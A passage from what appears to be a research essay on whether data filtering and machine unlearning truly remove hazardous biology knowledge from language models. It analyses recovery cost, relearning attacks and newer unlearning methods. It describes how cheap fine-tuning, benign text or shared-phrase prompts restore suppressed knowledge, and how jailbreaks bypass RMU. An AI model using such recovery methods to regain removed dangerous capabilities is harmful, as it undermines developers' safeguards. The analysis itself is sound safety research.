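These are good reasons not to treat "we filtered the data" as proof that a model lacks the knowledge. But its behaviour in ordinary use isn't enough to establish inability either. Alkhatib and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't depend on how a developer controls the outputs, so a model that still has the knowledge could meet it with a good output filter, even though the filter isn't part of the weights. They also acknowledge that their guarantees may fail when attackers deliberately probe for the forgotten material. An argument for inability should rest on what the model does after people have removed the safeguards and tried to bring the capability back.

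Origin is still useful as evidence about that behaviour. Unlearning may leave behind part of what a model knew, which can't happen if the model never had the knowledge. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods that save compute by making local changes to a finished model can't be expected to match retraining, because their results depend on how the model was trained before. So it seems reasonable to require more testing of an unlearned model than of a filtered one, and perhaps more of a filtered model than of one that was always weak in biology generally. But this concerns how much evidence a developer should provide. If the two models fail in the same way after equally thorough testing, origin gives little reason to describe them differently.

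### Upkeep, secure weights and reversal

Restraints usually need upkeep, as a jail needs guards. The routine that Clymer and colleagues describe needs a developer who keeps checking the model and erasing what it has relearned. But inability arguments also need some upkeep, because the developer must show that the system will remain incapable throughout its deployment. Clymer and colleagues suggest either monitoring its capabilities continuously or forecasting them and leaving a comfortable safety margin.

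The removal routine is distinctive because it includes a second erasure. A developer who counts on erasing the knowledge again is relying on its own future actions, so that reliance belongs in a control argument even if the model lacks the capability today. If a model's weights stay fixed and it keeps no memory between conversations, there is nothing to erase a second time.

A stronger argument for calling removal a restraint is that it depends on secure weights, as control arguments do, because someone who stole a filtered or unlearned model could try to train the knowledge back in. But the stolen copy would still lack that knowledge at first, whereas it would come without the monitoring program, which runs on the developer's servers. This is why O'Brien and colleagues could propose filtering as a safeguard for models that anyone may download. Clymer and colleagues point out that monitoring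 for an inability argument also requires secure weights, so the need for security doesn't by itself turn an inability into a restraint.

If anyone with the weights could easily restore the capability, the developer has to guard the weights and can't say the model is incapable in the sense the safety case requires.

The last argument is that removal can be undone, just as a prisoner can be released. But a restraint normally leaves the restrained capability intact. A released prisoner doesn't have to relearn how to walk. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) similarly contrasts safety training, which leaves a model's capabilities in place and teaches it when to use them, with unlearning, which aims to eliminate them.

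A filtered model has no restraint to switch off, since deleting the filtering program after training does not change the model. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the model, and undoing it makes that knowledge usable again, so "restraint" is the right word for a suppressed model, even if its developer describes the knowledge as removed. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* notes that many unlearning methods mask knowledge in this way.

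A defender of the restraint view could reply that some restraints take away part of a capability. Owners clip pet birds' flight feathers to keep the birds from flying off, and clip them again when new feathers grow in after a moult. A closely clipped bird can't fly, yet most people would call clipping a restraint. The comparison fits rather well with the routine of erasing a capability from a model, checking for it and erasing it again. But clipping seems like a restraint largely because the bird keeps everything else it needs to fly, and because the feathers grow back on their own.

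An unlearned model that regains virology after training on unrelated text is like the clipped bird. A filtered model is harder to classify. It may keep most of the general biology that virology builds on, but it won't regain the missing part by itself unless it can work it out from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues warn that models may be able to reconstruct capabilities even after unlearning has succeeded. If a filtered model could do the same without being taught, it would be like the clipped bird too.

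## The view that inability depends on conditions and cost

On the third view, saying that a model can't do something is incomplete without specifying the tools available, the amount of further training and who is using the model. Similarly, a closely clipped bird can't fly today but probably will after its next moult, so whether it "can fly" depends partly on how long one is prepared to wait. O'Brien and colleagues already report their main result in roughly this conditional form, as resistance to fine-tuning up to a stated number of steps and tokens.

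### What philosophers mean by an ability

Philosophers noticed long before language models that "can" needs this kind of completion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), revised in 2025, illustrates the common distinction between specific and general abilities with two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and so has the specific ability to serve. The other has no racquet and is miles from any court, so can't serve right now but still has the general ability to.

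The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin makes a related distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal makeup, and wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Two exact duplicates always share their narrow abilities. If applied to language models, this means that two copies with the same weights have the same narrow abilities, whatever filters or search tools the developer puts around them. A perfect output filter would remove a wide ability but not the narrow one. So a company that says its model can't explain how to culture a virus may be describing the weights or the whole product.

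The best-known definition of ability is the conditional analysis, on which a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This often gives the right answer, but there are counterexamples in both directions. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely had the ability to make it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red candies, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would succeed in taking one if they tried, but seems unable to take one because they can't bring themselves to try.

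Like one missed putt, one wrong answer from a language model shows little, so testers need to ask many questions in different ways. The candy case raises the harder problem of what would count as trying. One workable test is whether the model's answers depend on what the question asks. A model is attempting addition, for instance, if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. By this test, a model that declines every question about viruses isn't trying to answer them, so its refusals are no evidence of inability. The same is true of the answers from a model trained to pick multiple-choice answers at random whenever a question mentions a virus, or from an unlearned model that produces the same sort of gibberish whatever the question. A low score is better evidence of inability when the model gives sensible but mistaken answers.

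If refusal training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to attempt the task. The conditional analysis would still imply that the model is able to do it, because it would succeed if it tried. Many people would hesitate to say so, just as they hesitate over the candy. One way to resolve this is to ask what it would take to get the model to try. If fine-tuning on ten examples is enough, the hesitation should mostly disappear.

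Conditional definitions have similar trouble with objects. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck, and so is a glass that would turn into steel just before the blow. Philosophers call the packing a mask and the transformation a fink. An output filter is much like a mask, while circuit breaking is closer to a fink because it scrambles the model's internal activity as a harmful answer begins. Some philosophers therefore define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, which a person can keep even while something blocks it. This definition helps with masks and finks, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that it shares some of the conditional analysis's other problems.

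A different approach, which comes closest to the third view, says that someone is able to do something if they do it in at least one possible situation where certain facts are held fixed. In one version, the context determines which facts. Suppose Jane knows how to ride a bicycle but a thief has taken hers. She can't ride to work if we hold the theft fixed, but she can if we hold only her body and training fixed. For a language model, we might hold fixed the weights and the filters, only the weights, or the starting weights and a limit on further training.

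Fine-tuning produces a different model, so its success is only indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. The less training was needed, the stronger the evidence, so the amount of training is a natural measure of how far the original model was from having the ability.

Even when nobody changes a model's weights, whether it can do a task depends on how much computation is available. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves a model's reasoning, sorts tasks by the model's chance of solving them within a limited amount of computation. Tasks with a chance near zero count as practically impossible, those above a chosen level count as capabilities, and those in between are uncertain. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 5,000 attempts have a better than 99% chance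 of producing at least one correct answer. The user would still need a way to recognise it.

### Four people who don't speak Finnish

Suppose someone asks four people to say a sentence in Finnish, and none of them does. They look the same from across the room, but the first never learned Finnish, the second spoke it as a small child and has forgotten it, the third is fluent but has sworn never to speak it again, and the fourth is fluent but gagged.

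On the conditional analysis, only the person under oath can speak Finnish, because only they would succeed if they tried. The gagged person counts as unable, just like the two who don't know the language. Distinguishing general from specific ability corrects this, since the gagged person has lost only the specific ability.

Aristotle also distinguished two senses of being capable of knowing something in *On the Soul*. A person who has never studied grammar is capable of knowing it in the sense that human beings can learn such things. A person who has studied it can use what they know whenever they like, if nothing outside them gets in the way. The untaught person has only the capacity to learn Finnish, while the gagged speaker and the one under oath have already learned it. The person who has forgotten Finnish fits neither description very well, because they did learn it but can't use it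 just by deciding to.

A model trained on perfectly filtered data resembles the untaught person, a model trained to refuse resembles the person who took the oath, and a model behind an output filter resembles the person who is gagged. Unlearning is meant to produce something like forgetting, or ideally something like never having learned. In practice, it is hard to tell someone who has forgotten Finnish from someone who never learned it when both fail every question on a Finnish exam.

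### Savings in relearning

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much of a learned series remained in memory by timing how long it took to relearn. The psychologist Roediger (1985) considers this perhaps the most ingenious part of Ebbinghaus's methods. A test of whether someone can recite a poem has only two main outcomes, success or failure. But a person who learned the poem six months ago and can't recall a line of it may relearn it faster than they first learned it, like the lapsed Latin student.

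Ebbinghaus used the term "savings" for the share of the original learning time that a learner doesn't need when relearning the material. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that the measure doesn't depend on how strongly the person first learned the material or on how long they studied it. Researchers can therefore use it to compare memories acquired in quite different ways.

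Suppose the untaught person needs 600 hours of lessons to pass a conversation exam in Finnish, and the person who has forgotten the language needs 150. Relative to the untaught person, the savings are 1 − 150/600, or 75%. The two fluent people need no lessons.

| Person | Has learned Finnish | Would speak it on trying | Lessons needed | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | No | No | 600 hours | 0% |
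| Has forgotten it | Yes | No | 150 hours | 75% |
| Under oath | Yes | Yes | None | 100% |
| Gagged | Yes | Only without the gag | None | 100% |

The same calculation can be made for a language model:

savings = 1 − (recovery cost of the treated model ÷ cost for the never-trained baseline)

Savings are measured by training both models to the same level of performance. If the treated model relearns the subject at the same rate as a model that never saw it, savings are zero, and there is no sign that any knowledge was left. If it relearns almost at once, savings are close to 100%, and the developer probably only suppressed the knowledge. Savings could also be negative if the treatment made the subject harder to learn than it is for a model that never saw it.

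This use of Ebbinghaus's measure is an illustration, not an established standard, but unlearning researchers have a similar measure. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes relearn time, the number of passes through the removed data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy on that data. It also describes an "Anamnesis Index" based on relearn time. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, while a much lower value suggests that information remains. Higher values therefore mean lower savings, and 1 corresponds roughly to savings of zero. The survey rates relearn time as easy to understand but weak as a test.

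Ebbinghaus could compare a person's relearning with the same person's first learning. That isn't possible for a language model, because pretraining teaches it virology, French and cooking all at once, and nobody can say how much of the computation went to virology. Researchers have to use the never-trained baseline instead, so the result depends on how well that baseline approximates first learning.

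### The never-trained baseline as a standard

Researchers used this baseline to judge unlearning before anyone applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) measures effectiveness as the absolute difference between the test scores of the unlearned model and a model retrained without the data. The aim is to match the retrained model's score, so an unlearned model that scores much lower has failed, just as one that scores much higher has.

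*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) still takes the retrained model's results as the target for its own method, which it tests on image classifiers. Retraining a classifier from scratch took 701 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for the new method, so the researchers could produce as many retrained baselines as they needed. For a large language model, producing a baseline requires paying for pretraining a second time. Developers of leading models will therefore rarely have a true baseline and have to estimate one from smaller models.

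The imitation experiments by Lee and colleagues showed that matching the baseline's test score isn't enough either. Measuring savings is useful because it compares the two models during further training, when a hidden difference can still appear.

Rathi and Radford provide numbers that can be used in the formula, although they don't calculate savings themselves. They took models of 1.8 billion weights and counted how many tokens of medical text each had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For each model they used the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made at each step) that reached this level in the fewest steps. One model had been unlearned with RMU, which pushes the internal activity for forget-set text towards a random direction. It needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than a model trained on text from which a filter had removed whole medical documents,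 which gives savings of about 33%.

However, they also compared the same unlearned model with two other filtered models, and the result changed considerably with the baseline. One filtered model could read medical words as context but didn't learn to predict them, and the unlearned model needed about 67% fewer tokens than it did. For the other, the filter replaced each medical word with a placeholder, and the unlearned model needed about 92% fewer tokens.

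The 92% figure is probably the most accurate, because a document filter leaves in stray medical sentences in documents about other things, and a model can learn from them. But the baseline model for that figure was trained on text full of placeholders, which might also have made it slow to learn medicine for some unrelated reason. A savings figure should therefore always come with a description of its baseline and the level of performance at which it was measured. The level matters because the unlearned model improved steeply at the very start of fine-tuning and the filtered models improved more gradually, so a lower target might well give higher savings.

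Savings also differ from recovery cost. Suppose a never-trained model can learn a subject for $50. A perfectly unlearned model would have zero savings, but anyone with $50 could still restore the capability. If the subject instead costs a never-trained model $100 million to learn and an unlearned model half as much, savings of 50% mean that the unlearning left a lot behind, but hardly anyone could afford the remaining $50 million. Savings help to show whether a capability was removed or suppressed, but recovery cost matters more for most safety decisions.

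### How far 305 million tokens goes

The resistance to fine-tuning reported in *Deep Ignorance* can be overstated, because the attacks were small compared with the original training. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens. Their longest fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, in two passes over the same documents, which is about 1/1,800 of the original training. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one afterwards. This is evidence of resistance up to that budget, but the experiment didn't test whether it would hold at 3 billion or 30 billion tokens.

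Comparing the attack with all of the original training makes it look smaller than it was, because most of the 550 billion tokens had nothing to do with biology. The stricter filter removed about 8.5% of the documents across all of training. If these were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, and the attack used about 1/150 as many. Even this ratio probably understates the attack, because much of the removed text must have been harmless, while the attack used papers that others had selected for their relevance.

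The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, a type of chip used for training AI, which comes to roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues call the budget "not a very large amount" and point out that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has what they need to run thousands more. Suitable text can cost far more than the computing. Li and colleagues had spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions. Someone who already has the right documents avoids most of that cost.

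A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one. The effort needed to recover a capability is whatever the easiest working method requires, so every successful attack sets an upper limit on it. A failed attack only rules out one method at one level of effort, and somebody may find a better method later. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour.

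On this view, whether a filtered model is able to help depends on who is using it. A casual user who asks about dangerous viruses gets poor answers, however they word their questions, so for them the model is unable to help. The same is true of a hobbyist who fine-tunes it on encyclopedia articles, which didn't help the filtered models. A group with a good collection of papers and a few hundred dollars would get a model that knows somewhat more. A well-funded organisation could hire biologists, gather tens of billions of tokens and repeat a large part of pretraining, and would presumably end up with a model that knows about as much as the unfiltered one. For that organisation, the filtered model is able to help, or is at least a usable starting point.

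These descriptions are all true of the same weights, just as it can be true both that Jane can ride a bicycle and that she can't ride to work today.

The well-funded organisation might still choose not to restore a model's biology knowledge, since nobody would pay to do that if they could get the same help elsewhere for less. O'Brien and colleagues say that their models are weaker than existing open-weight models of comparable size. So for an open-weight release, what matters is often whether recovery costs more than the attacker's next best option.

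### Whether a cost can settle a safety decision

One objection is that this view removes a distinction people need. A company has to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and "unable relative to a budget of $10,000" doesn't settle whether the model has the capability. Enough training can teach almost any large network almost anything, so nearly every model is able relative to some budget. A developer can also make the claim of inability true by choosing a small enough budget.

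This complaint also has a philosophical version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can accept that sentences with "can" change their meaning with context and still find it implausible that an agent's abilities depend on the speaker's interests. For example, Jane's ability to ride a bicycle doesn't change with the conversation.

The complaint is right about Jane's skill, but the third view can accept that. How much effort it would take to restore a capability, with a given method and given data, is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Our interests affect how much effort we decide is enough to count as inability. Similarly, manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes the door should hold against specified tools, and some safes are harder to break into than others even though all of them can eventually be opened.

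The inability argument in a safety case already depends on such a cutoff. When Clymer and colleagues refer to any "realistic" setting, they presumably exclude an attacker who spends as much as the original developer did, and their fine-tuning requirement doesn't specify how much fine-tuning. Under the third view, the developer should state both limits in numbers.

The company whose model fell from 70% to 27% on a biosecurity test wanted extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%. It could count the model as unable, for a particular kind of release, if raising the score back above 50% would take more than a stated amount of resources with the best known method. For customers who can only send prompts, the model only has to withstand prompting. For customers who may fine-tune it, the company could limit each of them to 10 million tokens. If its tests show that the score stays below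 50% after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of well-chosen text, that limit leaves a thirtyfold margin.

However, the limit on customers is itself a restraint, and a determined customer might open several accounts and find a way to combine the results. The company's argument therefore relies on both an inability that holds up to 300 million tokens and a restraint that keeps customers well below that number, which is a good reason to think that neither word fits on its own.

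Publishing the weights removes the limit. The threshold then has to exceed what any plausible attacker would spend, for as long as copies of the model circulate. The recovery cost falls as computing gets cheaper and attack methods improve, even if the model doesn't change, so a threshold that seems high enough at release may be too low three years later.

There is also no agreed way to measure the cost of recovering a capability. Casper and colleagues note that researchers count different things, including tokens, steps, computation and effort, and that the results of fine-tuning attacks are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A developer who tests with badly chosen settings will overestimate the cost. An independent tester trying hard to bring the capability back would give a better estimate.

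The objection is strongest when applied to setting a threshold on recovery cost. A threshold gives a definite answer, but choosing one requires guessing who the attackers are and what they already have. O'Brien and colleagues observe that the risks of an open-weight model depend partly on the resources and goals of outsiders, which the developer doesn't control. A developer can therefore test its model thoroughly and still be wrong about the attackers. Leaving the threshold unstated doesn't avoid this problem, because a developer who calls a model "unable" has made the same guess without disclosing it.

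## Relearning tests on unlearned models

Developers rarely have a baseline model that was never trained on the removed material, so researchers have looked for tests that need only the unlearned model. In most of these tests, researchers train the model a little further and check whether the old knowledge returns. If it does, and the extra training could not have taught it, then unlearning only hid the knowledge.

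### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent is an early and still common way to unlearn. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a passage. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the passages to be forgotten (the forget set), so each step makes those passages less likely. Jang, Yoon and colleagues used it to make models forget particular strings of text in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). Larger models lost little or no general ability, and forgetting the passages in sequence worked better than all at once.

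The loss has no upper limit, so a model can always get worse at predicting a passage. If the training goes on for too long, it wrecks the rest of the model as well. Developers therefore often add a term that rewards normal performance on the retain set, and call the combination gradient difference. The training then minimises

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where α sets how much the retain set counts.

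Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which many later researchers have used as their point of comparison. It acts on the model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token and passes on to the next layer. The developer first picks a random direction, which stays the same throughout, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Training then adjusts some of the lower layers to reduce a loss with two parts:

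average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

Here h(t) is the model's activity on token t at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the frozen copy's activity on the same token, u is the random direction, and c sets how far to push the activity in that direction. The first term is small when text from the forget set produces the same meaningless activity regardless of its topic. The second term is small when text from the retain set produces the same activity as before. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to scramble the activity on all text. A variant called Adaptive RMU sets c according to the size of the activity on the forget set (*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, 2026).

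Gradient ascent penalises certain outputs and RMU penalises certain internal activity, but neither method has a term for erasing a fact. A network can satisfy either penalty while the weights that encode the fact stay mostly unchanged. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as acting almost like a switch. The model is very sensitive to keywords, and once a prompt mentions something hazardous, the model's internal activity is distorted on every token that follows.

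Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, likewise think that the random vector adds noise to the network that interferes with the model's access to what it knows. They tried a variant in which the target is the original activity plus a fixed vector. With a random vector, Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. With a direction associated with truthful answers, the score fell to 28.2%, and the model did better than before on a test of truthfulness. This fits the noise explanation quite well, because the training target in this variant still contains the original activity, so the method seems to bury the information under something larger.

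### Splitting the facts into two groups

The speed at which a model relearns the forget set is hard to interpret, because training on that set also teaches the answers. Fast relearning suggests that the knowledge was still there, but "fast" needs a baseline, which is how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this. They start from a strict definition of erasure. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after pretraining would have been slightly different. Unlearning has erased the fact if the final weights would have come out the same in either case, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the unlearned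 weights and the answer must be zero:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
2. Split them at random into retraining facts and held-out facts.
3. Unlearn all of them.
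4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the retraining facts only.
5. Test it on the held-out facts.

If retraining an unlearned model on some of the removed facts raises its score on the held-out ones, the weights must still have contained the held-out facts before retraining. The retraining facts couldn't have supplied the answers, because knowing when the World Health Organization began doesn't help anyone work out when the Panama Canal opened, and luck can't account for a large rise over many questions. Retraining probably reverses a general tendency not to answer questions of this kind, which affects both groups of facts because unlearning covered both.

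The proof depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this directly for one of their four datasets, which pairs invented names with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of the birth years, trained it on some, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Real facts are less independent, so Deeb and Roger removed questions from the WMDP benchmark that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions, and they grouped the subjects of the MMLU exam so that the groups had little in common.

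The test also gave the right answer on a model known to have kept the knowledge. Deeb and Roger trained only the first half of the model's layers on the birthdays, until it got 98% of them right. They then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be in the first. The model's score on the birthdays it was meant to forget fell to 35%. After retraining on some of them, it quickly recovered to 83% on the others.

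### The results from 2024

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers), mostly to Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They first considered only unlearning that lowered the model's score on the retain set by no more than 5%. Each group had 157 facts, and they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. To make sure that wording didn't explain the results, they used plain sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it.

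RMU and gradient difference lowered scores substantially, but retraining restored most of the loss. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score after retraining, on facts held out of the retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower the score on the retain set to 25%, the model still recovered much of the information RMU was meant to remove.

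The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because the scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70%, 88% recovery means a score of about 62%, but guessing alone would give 25%. With those 25 points subtracted from both scores, the attack recovered about four-fifths of the knowledge, which is still far too much to call the knowledge erased.

The random birthdays were an exception. The model had learned these by fine-tuning, and the recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers. RMU again failed. Some erasure therefore seems possible, at least for shallowly learned facts. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for pretrained knowledge, which is what developers usually want to remove.

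Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, restored unlearned knowledge by training models on text that looked harmless, which they called benign relearning. After training on public medical articles, one unlearned model produced harmful information about biological weapons. After training on general information about the Harry Potter books, another recited passages that it had memorised and then unlearned. The Harry Potter result is clearer evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. Medical articles might teach a model something relevant to weapons, but a summary of a novel doesn't contain the novel's sentences, so the model must have kept them. Hu and colleagues concluded that the unlearning methods of the time merely suppressed outputs.

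These results also cast doubt on the linear probe that Li and colleagues offered as evidence that unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on RMU models even though hand-crafted jailbreaks can still get answers out of them. A probe can only find information that is present in the model's activations, and RMU works by scrambling them.

### How harmless text brings knowledge back

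Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that when training on harmless text restores forgotten material, the form of the text matters more than its subject. In an earlier benchmark, texts more closely related to the forgotten subject had seemed to restore more, but those sets were also larger and so gave the model more training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the difference disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, even meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

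They then ran a more controlled experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They had a model unlearn ten of the authors and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a place and date of birth. One set of retraining questions covered the same ten authors but asked for other facts, such as where they were born. The other set asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

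After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, even though those questions contained the authors' names. Training on similarly worded questions about different authors restored the names after a few updates.

Every answer began with something like "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Gradient ascent can make the whole sentence unlikely by making the repeated phrase unlikely, and the measurements indicated that it had suppressed the phrase much more than the names. This seems to explain why the names returned once retraining restored the phrase. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, so that the answers no longer shared a phrase, the names did not return after 50 steps of unlearning.

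The remedy requires few resources and is worth adopting, but it may not work as well on dangerous knowledge. The model had learned about the fictitious authors through fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's model had learned the birthdays, and facts learned this way are easier to remove.

The experiment's result is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They could reject training data about viruses, but they can't easily reject harmless questions that share wording with the forget set, and a customer might submit such questions innocently.

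### A newer method under attack

Unlearning methods have improved since 2024, mostly by doing less damage to the model's other capabilities. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more precise methods, K-FADE. It estimates how each possible change to the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set, then takes a few large steps that make the forget set less likely while altering those outputs as little as possible. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the biosecurity score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as much as RMU and a third method, ELM, did. MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%, and the model's answers to ordinary instructions changed less than with either other method.

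McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned all three unlearned models for 200 steps, with eight text samples per step. They tried encyclopedia articles, non-hazardous biology papers, and a small part of the forget set. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the biosecurity performance. The encyclopedia articles alone returned the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE was the most resistant to relearning from those articles, but text on related subjects restored its performance. McKinney and colleagues say that the method doesn't protect open-weight models.

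They suggest that the developer could instead save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning. This lowered the biosecurity score again, even for models trained on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with the other methods. It is a low-compute version of the removal routine that Clymer and colleagues describe, and it also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights.

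### Why recovery is cheap

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) offered one explanation before most of these experiments, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. Instead, the model usually learns a small transformation on top of them, which they call a "wrapper", and this gives the impression that the capabilities have changed. When the researchers trained the model further on a task for which the wrapped capability was useful, it began using the capability again after only a few steps.

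Most unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, so on this hypothesis it would mostly add a wrapper too. The hypothesis also fits the exception for random birthdays. If fine-tuning put the birthdays in such a wrapper, more fine-tuning could plausibly remove them.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested a similar idea in networks simple enough to read. Each network had two layers and learned to recognise whether a set of true-or-false inputs satisfied a logical formula made of several clauses. Researchers can see each clause directly in the weights of such a network. Kodama and colleagues treated one clause as the knowledge to remove and tried three methods:

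- gradient ascent on that clause
- a "task vector", which means training a copy of the network to be better at the clause, recording how its weights change, and subtracting that change from the original
- distillation, which means training a second network to imitate the first one on everything except the clause

After gradient ascent or the task vector, the networks failed to recognise the clause, but the weight pattern that encoded it pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. Kodama and colleagues then trained the networks on only the other clauses. The networks recovered the missing clause in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after the task vector. The distilled networks, whose weights did not resemble the original pattern, never recovered it.

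They also examined how the weights moved during recovery. For the task vector, on average over 90% of this movement was along the line that unlearning had moved the weights, and they report similar results for gradient ascent. Training on the other clauses therefore seems to pull the network back towards its old weights, rather than just randomly disturbing weights that unlearning had left slightly out of place. This is presumably because the old weights suit the whole formula.

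Networks this small are very different from language models, and the result is weak evidence about how often recovery happens in practice. But it is useful because researchers can see the hidden knowledge in the weights instead of inferring it from a test score.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a full-sized language model by comparing the model's internal activity before unlearning, after it, and after a relearning attack. Activity on the forget set varies a lot along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only a little along many others. Unlearning mostly changed activity along the few shared directions. Those changes were the easiest to undo, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of them.

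Their theory, which treats training as approximately linear, gives a formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × number of steps)

where the variance says how much the activity varies along that direction, and c is a constant unrelated to the c in RMU. Suppose that c × variance × steps comes to 3 for one of the shared directions. The attack then reverses about 95% of the change along it. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only about 3%. Ordinary unlearning therefore puts its changes where an attacker can reverse them most cheaply.

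### A method that resists

This suggests a remedy, which Xiao and colleagues call Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before computing the unlearning loss, they remove the shared directions from the activity, so the training has to make its changes along the other directions. They used the split-facts test to evaluate MCU with two basic methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the layers thought to hold factual knowledge away from their original values. They also combined MCU with an existing technique, CIR, which removes the shared directions from each update to the weights. The table shows their results on the biosecurity questions for a version of Llama with 8 billion weights.

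| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Biosecurity score after unlearning | Biosecurity score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% (no unlearning) | Not reported |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

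Even after retraining, the model in the last row scores about what guessing would give, and it has lost almost none of its general knowledge. On the cybersecurity questions, the same combination scored 31.6% after retraining, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

However, MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. It made little difference when added to RMU alone, and most of the gain over MLP Breaking comes from CIR. The outcome also depends on tuning. When Xiao and colleagues removed two shared directions instead of eight, the biosecurity score after retraining rose to 36.7%.

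They are also clear that they concentrated on relearning, and that jailbreaks or compressing the weights might bring the knowledge back by another route.

### When nothing comes back

A relearning attack can fail for reasons other than erasure. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) ran the same relearning attack on models that had gone through 11 unlearning methods. Models unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points on the forgotten questions, and those unlearned with Adaptive RMU regained about 30. Those unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other method regained about one point or less. Judging by these figures alone would be misleading, because gradient ascent would look like the safer method.

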